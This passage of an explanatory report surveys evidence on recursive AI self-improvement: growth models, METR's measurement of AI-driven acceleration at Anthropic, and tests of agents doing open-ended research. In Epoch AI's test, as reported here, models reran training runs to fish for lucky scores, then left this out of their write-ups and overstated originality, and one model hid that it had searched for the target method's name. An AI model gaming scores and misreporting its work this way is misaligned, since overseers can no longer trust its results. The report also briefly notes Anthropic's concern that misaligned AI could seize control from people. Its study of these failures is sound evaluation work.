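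The loops that could become very short seem to have the least room for improvement, while those with the most room include physical work or long computations. Unlimited growth needs both short cycles and continuing gains. But the loops feed one another. A model with better tools can design a better post-training method, and both can help with the next pretraining run. Forethought acknowledges in its note that improvements which avoid retraining could allow a very fast takeoff, but its estimates leave them out.

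Coordination may also limit how fast the loop can run. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that under standard growth equations, progress at any moment can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as technology for dividing and combining their work improves. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual explosion occurs. A slower rise makes the explosion slower, and if the rise is too slow, growth may remain exponential, though faster than before. Because AI agents can share code and results instantly, he expects automation to raise the ceiling a lot in one jump, but nobody has measured how it would rise after that.

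### Burtsev's model of feedback delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a smooth equation. An improvement made today affects research productivity only after a time τ, which he sets at half a year. Whether the improvement then grows or fades depends on a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. σ, the hardening rate, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, as in Fermi's reactor.

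Adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged in the basic model. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate below ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. If R is 2 and τ is half a year, the effect can at most double every six months.

Burtsev and Ord agree that a fixed delay rules out a singularity caused by the loop. But Ord allows the gain per cycle to keep growing, so progress can outpace any exponential even if every cycle takes the same time. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current methods, which eventually brings R back below 1. A new method could raise the limit and start another burst.

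Ord simulates several strengths of feedback and records the time between two points on his capability scale, which he labels AGI and superintelligence. Without feedback, the interval is 72 years. It falls to 12 years with a fairly weak loop, in which R rises only slightly above 1, to 2.7 years with a stronger one, and to 0.45 years with the strongest. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly and Ord chose where to place both points.

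In the strongest simulated case, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is less than the half-year delay in the loop. All the feedback driving that change comes from systems that had not yet reached AGI, whose improvements were already on the way. A six-month delay in the loop therefore does not give people six months' warning after AGI arrives.

### Fast growth without a singularity

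Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a minimum. If each cycle also improves AI by a constant proportion, growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the cycle, and becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the cycle can't get any shorter. It finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability.

The growth rate of the machine-speed exponential would depend on the gain per cycle as well as the floor. If each two-week cycle improved capability by 10%, capability would grow about 12-fold in a year. If capability here means software efficiency, that is only about twice the rate that Chan and colleagues start from. If each two-week cycle doubled capability, it would grow 67 million-fold in a year.

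This makes Bostrom's takeoff of minutes to days harder to believe, because even one new pretraining run would take longer. A takeoff that fast would need an enormous gain from a single cycle, or from changes that avoid retraining. A takeoff lasting months or a few years remains about as plausible as before.

Ord warns that self-improvement is not safe just because a singularity is hard to reach. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people would have to settle questions such as what rights digital beings should have far faster than existing institutions were designed to work.

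The shape of the capability curve also wouldn't reliably show what was coming. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue that pattern forever without a singularity, though many people would take it for the start of one. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 99% to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though the AI may still be poor at everything else. Ord thinks METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has the same weakness.

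He therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training. These figures would show whether the cycle was still getting shorter. But reports from individual companies could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry. In Burtsev's model, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low for either to sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gained 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published research or shared tools, the number for the pair would be 1.2.

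## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Chan and colleagues' calculation, like Ord's, depends on figures that AI companies rarely publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR see some of these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, addresses the third of the four claims called foom, which is that progress in AI accelerates. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

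### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw test results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

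Anthropic did not pay for METR's assessment. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR used the tokens mostly to analyze data for this assessment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to want to look both fast and careful.

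The bigger problem is that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, which they did. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

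Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked and how well. But readers must trust METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.

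### How AECI measures a rate of progress

The public part of the case is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models fail almost all of its questions and later ones pass almost all of them. The index gets around this by combining many benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. A standard form of the equation is

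expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the questions right. Models don't all have to take the same tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the company's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link this data to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to those on the public index.

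Analysts look for acceleration by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the later line in METR's graph as rising about 29 points a year. If the ratio is 1.9, the earlier line would have risen about 15 points a year.

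The method is less reliable when models score close to 100%. If a is 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 95%, and one 40 points above it about 98%, so a few badly worded questions could hide ten points of progress. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Developers also write harder benchmarks in response to better models, and dprkay suggests that this might make the index tend towards a straight line whatever the underlying progress looks like.

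### About twice the earlier pace

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the year to October 2026 brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace. The interval covers only the statistical noise in one version of the analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

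METR's overall judgment, based partly on the redacted evidence, is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The estimate depends heavily on which models the graph includes. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added. With public models alone, one can argue that the pace never changed and that scores jumped once, in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. An unusually large model could cause such a jump without any change in the speed of research.

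METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay redrew the graph to allow for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69. This fairly simple reading of the same points gives an acceleration that is smaller than METR's but still considerable.

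When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic could have sped up more than the pooled figure suggests. Either way, the 1.9 figure applies only to Anthropic, not to the whole field.

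### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%, and calls this substantially uncertain. The estimate applies only to that date because METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast.

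Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%, among other things, which makes rival explanations hard to rule out. The best one comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still running when METR published. On the public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year or so later.

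This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers, since a company catching up would show a sharper bend than the whole field. It also fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered at the start. It explains less well why METR, after seeing the internal data, thought that AI had since become the main cause. The interviews are also inconclusive. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another gave a "favored interpretation" that is redacted in the public version, which shows only that it is a non-AI factor.

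Even if the 80% figure is right, people still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Progress at Anthropic may therefore have doubled in speed well before full automation, which is where Chan and colleagues' calculation begins.

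### What the companies' own figures add

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much approved code into the shared codebase per day as in 2024. The amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. This timing supports METR's view that AI contributed, but Anthropic says counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

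The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to foom, but it does not explain a large speed-up by itself. If the shares referred to working time, and AI took over 26% of the work and left the rest unchanged, people would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still supervise closely.

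Anthropic had made its own estimate of the overall acceleration before METR finished. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. It matters whether the public wording was fair because a factor of two is also one of the company's early-warning thresholds, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it.

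OpenAI's figures show a similar growth in use. The share of its research compute devoted to AI coding rose 100-fold. Token spending per researcher also doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 a day at the 90th percentile, according to dprkay's reading of a graph OpenAI published. These figures measure inputs to research, and OpenAI could be spending a lot on tokens that contribute little.

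A different set of OpenAI's figures gives the strongest reason to doubt that benchmark scores reflect real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Forecasters often estimate this length from a model's score on the capability index, and their estimates are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's figure grew from June to October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If benchmark scores are rising faster than usefulness at real work, METR's 1.9 overstates the acceleration that matters.

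METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks partly because code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough to use. In an earlier study in METR's research notes, software maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark and found roughly half of the code that passed the tests unacceptable. Open-ended research has even fewer automatic tests, and agents have so far done poorly at it.

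In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to find out whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Anyone can use such records to check for acceleration, and they do not depend on benchmarks or on a company's permission to publish. They lag, however, because a company can use an unreleased model, and keep the algorithms it finds, for months before any of this becomes public. A surge of discoveries would also show only that AI was good at finding things, and its effect on the next model would have to be measured separately.

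### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in research labor

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because progress also depends on things other than their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

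First, Cotra separates software from training compute. She treats a model's capability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add, so if efficiency grows at rate s and training compute at rate c, effective compute grows at s + c. To double that rate while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. That is 3 times if software and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if software contributed twice as much. Her range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

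Second, she separates labor from experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^½ × experimental compute^½

If experimental compute follows its previous trend, doubling the speed of software progress requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

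The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and compute growth were just enough to offset this and keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor now has to grow faster to maintain the new pace. The number of human researchers is growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary speed-up would be perhaps tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

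A tenfold speed-up here means that everyone at the company can do everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. That would achieve more than having ten times as many employees, a distinction Yudkowsky also drew in 2008.

The second step matters most. The table shows how much faster researchers would have to work under different assumptions about the importance of labor, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

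| Weight of labor | Software progress 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute for experiments does not matter) | 2× | 2.5× | 3× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's model) | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.33 (compute is two thirds of research input) | 8× | 16× | 27× |

The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, Cotra's first two steps give a labor speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2. If algorithms have dominated recent progress, as Kaplan stated, then c/s is small, which also points to the lower part of her range.

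Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, but this agreement is weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the company's staff survey because of its small sample and its framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A month earlier, when the reported gain was fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that the gain was equivalent to staff doing everything four times as fast. People easily notice when Claude writes a program quickly, but tend to forget the time they spent debugging it.

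Still, unless METR's estimate is far too high, researchers have already had a speed-up that no amount of hiring could have provided, even though a doubling of overall progress sounds moderate. This speed-up is also some evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks. In Davidson's example with σ at 0.5, extra labor could at most double the speed of software progress, and Cotra's first step suggests that Anthropic may already have passed that limit.

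### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra writes that if the acceleration continues to compound, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, by about the end of 2027.

The argument depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. METR's graph shows a straight line after October 2025. If that line continues, each of the next two years would bring two years of progress at the old pace, which is fast but not an explosion. If the pace instead doubled every quarter, starting at twice the old rate, the four quarters would run at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the old pace, and the year would bring seven and a half years of progress. The public data can barely distinguish the early stages of these two scenarios. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would mean the curve is bending upwards, but notes that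 the error bars are very wide and the pattern may be noise.

Several things could stop the compounding. Token spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of the listed price, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unaffordable, although cheaper models would delay that. Reinforcement learning may already take so much of the training compute that its share cannot double again. If some of the present acceleration came from a large round of hiring, or from a late start with reasoning models, those gains will not recur. People would still have to choose the research directions even if an assistant made them ten times as fast, so progress could level off until AI can do that too.

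Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the extrapolation, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Forecasters have still taken METR's assessment seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model appears in the table, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario their group, the AI Futures Project, published the year before. They all now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.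 Before METR's assessment, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

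## Tests in which AI agents attempted open-ended research

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks, but foom requires AI that can also invent better methods without human direction. In 2026, Epoch AI and a Princeton-led team each tested whether agents could do this, and the agents failed both times.

### Epoch AI's test: rediscovering a training method

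*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. For the first round, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access so they could not find it.

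Each model got 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The models had to think of ideas, implement them, analyze the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then measured how much their methods improved on a strong existing method, compared with how much SDPO did. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 55 would have achieved half of SDPO's gain.

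On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain. But it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups made their research look better than it was. When they could not make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions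 of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

Owen and Bye cannot tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which uses up some of the time that automation saves. Without those checks, a self-improving AI could build its next model on methods that do not work.

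Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their results are hard to interpret because their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its write-up. Its score probably reflects memory more than invention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and it still could not match the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

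The test covers only one method and sets a standard that is hard to meet. SDPO is a published success, and a team of human researchers given the same problem and the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. The Princeton team reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, so Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from the underlying model.

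### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ordinary blind peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

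The first question was whether a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits, measured, and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers, and go off when new data made the model less accurate but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

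The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional money for GPUs, and full web access. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and collected reviews of their drafts by email. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the fault and fixed it. People stepped in to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts.

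Reviewers who had written the original papers rejected both results, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, reviewing the work on personas, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. In its own results, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique once the comparison was fair.

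Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the alarm. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's alternative resembled methods in two earlier papers. The alternative scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

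Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours because it showed some basic promise. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally new one. AI reviewers criticized the drafts for many of the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

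Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not overstate their results. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. Agents therefore do not always overstate their results, though these had no fixed score that they could raise by rerunning an experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced many of the same mistakes. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it did find a dataset with real changes in it. The evidence is fairly good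 that these agents could not do this kind of research in mid-2026. The reason is less clear, and the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become locked in to an early conclusion.

### Why AI can prove famous conjectures and still fail here

None of this shows that AI is incapable of original work. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In July the mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), still hoped that an AI would have to invent new techniques to solve many of the problems in one collection.

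The tasks differ in ways that matter for training an AI as well as for testing it.

| Task | What settles success | When feedback comes | Who chose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a small model train faster | An automatic score | After a short training run | People |
| Proving a famous conjecture | Whether every step of the proof is valid | When a person or program checks the proof | Mathematicians, often decades ago |
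| Matching SDPO | A score that varies at random | After a training run | Epoch AI |
| Answering the question of an unpublished paper | An expert's judgment | After days of work | The paper's authors |
| Choosing a company's research direction | Whether later models are better | After months | The company's researchers |

When a computer can check success quickly, an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep what works. Reinforcement learning can also train the agent on the results. Agents have beaten human records at speeding up the training of small models in this way, though the improvements are often modest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents adjust a model's training code by themselves. He considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. Most came from tuning existing settings, and one came from changing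 the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, so an automatic score can improve through luck.

The models in Epoch AI's test had an automatic score and still failed, so such a score is not always enough. Each attempt needed a training run, which limited how many ideas they could try, and chance could hide a small improvement or create the appearance of one. Attempting a mathematical proof requires no training run, and chance does not affect whether the proof is valid.

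In both experiments people had already chosen a worthwhile question, which makes the failures easier to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, explains that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may be due to a poor idea, poor execution or both. The agents therefore also failed at something easier than running a research programme, which a self-improvement loop without people would require.

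### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop is far too weak to run away:

1. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and this has not caused an explosion.
2. Real AI research is harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest.
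3. Impressive increases in AI's headline numbers bring sharply diminishing returns.
4. There is no sign of runaway acceleration.
5. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.
6. Better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace.
7. Progress gets harder because new ideas get harder to find.
8. The loop would therefore have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and OpenAI's own data also show it to be weak.

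His second argument is the best supported. Both experiments are consistent with it, and so is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capability index.

The fourth has held up less well, because METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic a few weeks later. The pace is no longer steady, though this finding doesn't show that the acceleration will run away.

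The arguments about resources and harder ideas are related. If companies have needed more chips and researchers every year to keep progress steady, some of AI's help only replaces growth they would otherwise have had to buy. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and compute to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste. These are good reasons to expect friction, but whether it is enough to keep self-improvement from accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

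Naam's figure of 5 to 10 looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. In the model he uses, by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needed a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' productivity to sustain itself, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold one. Because such gains compound, the right comparison is between logarithms:

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7

So the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. If the true gain was only twofold, the loop would need to be 3.3 times as strong. On the same threshold, Naam's range is right only if the gain was between about 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold. That is possible, but it requires most of the uncertain numbers to be low. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

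### Acceleration while people choose the directions

Even if agents never learn to choose good research directions, they could still greatly speed up the people who do. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, writes that AI can already automate a major part of AI R&D, which speeds up everyone working on it. Replying to a reader, he granted that there was little evidence of AI contributing major new insights. But he expected companies to move faster and need less labor if engineering alone kept improving.

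This reply answers the claim that progress cannot accelerate until AI does everything, but it is weaker as an argument for foom, because the human part of the work limits the speed-up. Suppose choosing directions and judging results take 20% of a project's time. If AI did the other 80% instantly, the project would finish five times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's engineering would help. A fivefold speed-up would still be enough for an intelligence explosion, with two and a half years of progress in six months, provided that experiments kept pace. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over the remaining 20% too, which is why hard-to-automate tasks matter so much in the growth models.

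People who take these weaknesses seriously can still expect superintelligence soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

### What a repeat of the tests would show

Epoch AI and the Princeton team both plan further rounds. They will need new questions each time, since a model that has read the answer is no longer being tested on whether it can come up with it. They will also need to let the strongest models use their full abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes such tests more valuable.

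If a new model matched most of ten human methods that it had never seen, on similar budgets and with accurate write-ups, that would be strong evidence that AI could do research without direction. It would also be evidence for foom if the model's methods still helped in large training runs and each new model needed much less time and compute to succeed than the last, though a single success would not support either conclusion.

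A good AI reviewer could matter as much as a good AI researcher. In the Princeton test, the agents' built-in AI reviewer never accepted their papers, but both papers were bad, so it may reject everything. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. If the test were repeated with strong human papers mixed in, and the AI reviewers could reliably pick them out, developers could use those judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning. Open-ended research would then become more like the checkable tasks at which AI improves fastest.

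We would learn little from another failure by the models of 2026, because most people who expect foom do not think that AI can replace researchers yet. Lifland and colleagues, however, expect AI to overtake the best human researchers during 2027, so their forecast would look wrong if the strongest models late that year still achieved about 15% of the human gain across many different problems. If those models' scores on checkable tasks had meanwhile kept rising, Naam's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to real research would look much stronger.

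## How Anthropic's models of mid-2026 were judged to pose low catastrophic risk

An AI that cannot do open-ended research cannot run a self-improvement loop without people. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in August 2026 when it judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July, including two unreleased ones. METR, which read a private version of the report, agreed in November that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning of runaway progress.

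### The harm and the evidence

The 186-page document considers three threats: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's fears about automated research. Very fast progress could change who holds power within and between countries, for example if an authoritarian government used a growing lead in AI to gain sudden advantages in war and surveillance. AI systems that had dangerous goals and did much of the research could use the technology they invented to take control of civilization from people. If AI automated AI research itself, progress might become fast enough to bring on many other dangers.

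The worst case Anthropic describes is an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compounds until a single year brings an "effective scaleup" of between a thousandfold and ten-billion-fold. Anthropic has no agreed figure for how likely this is, but considers effects on that scale at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do in research and development. It rated the risk low because it judged that the models of July 2026 could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", not because it doubted that foom could happen.

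One test behind this judgment was CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, the stronger of the two unreleased models, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

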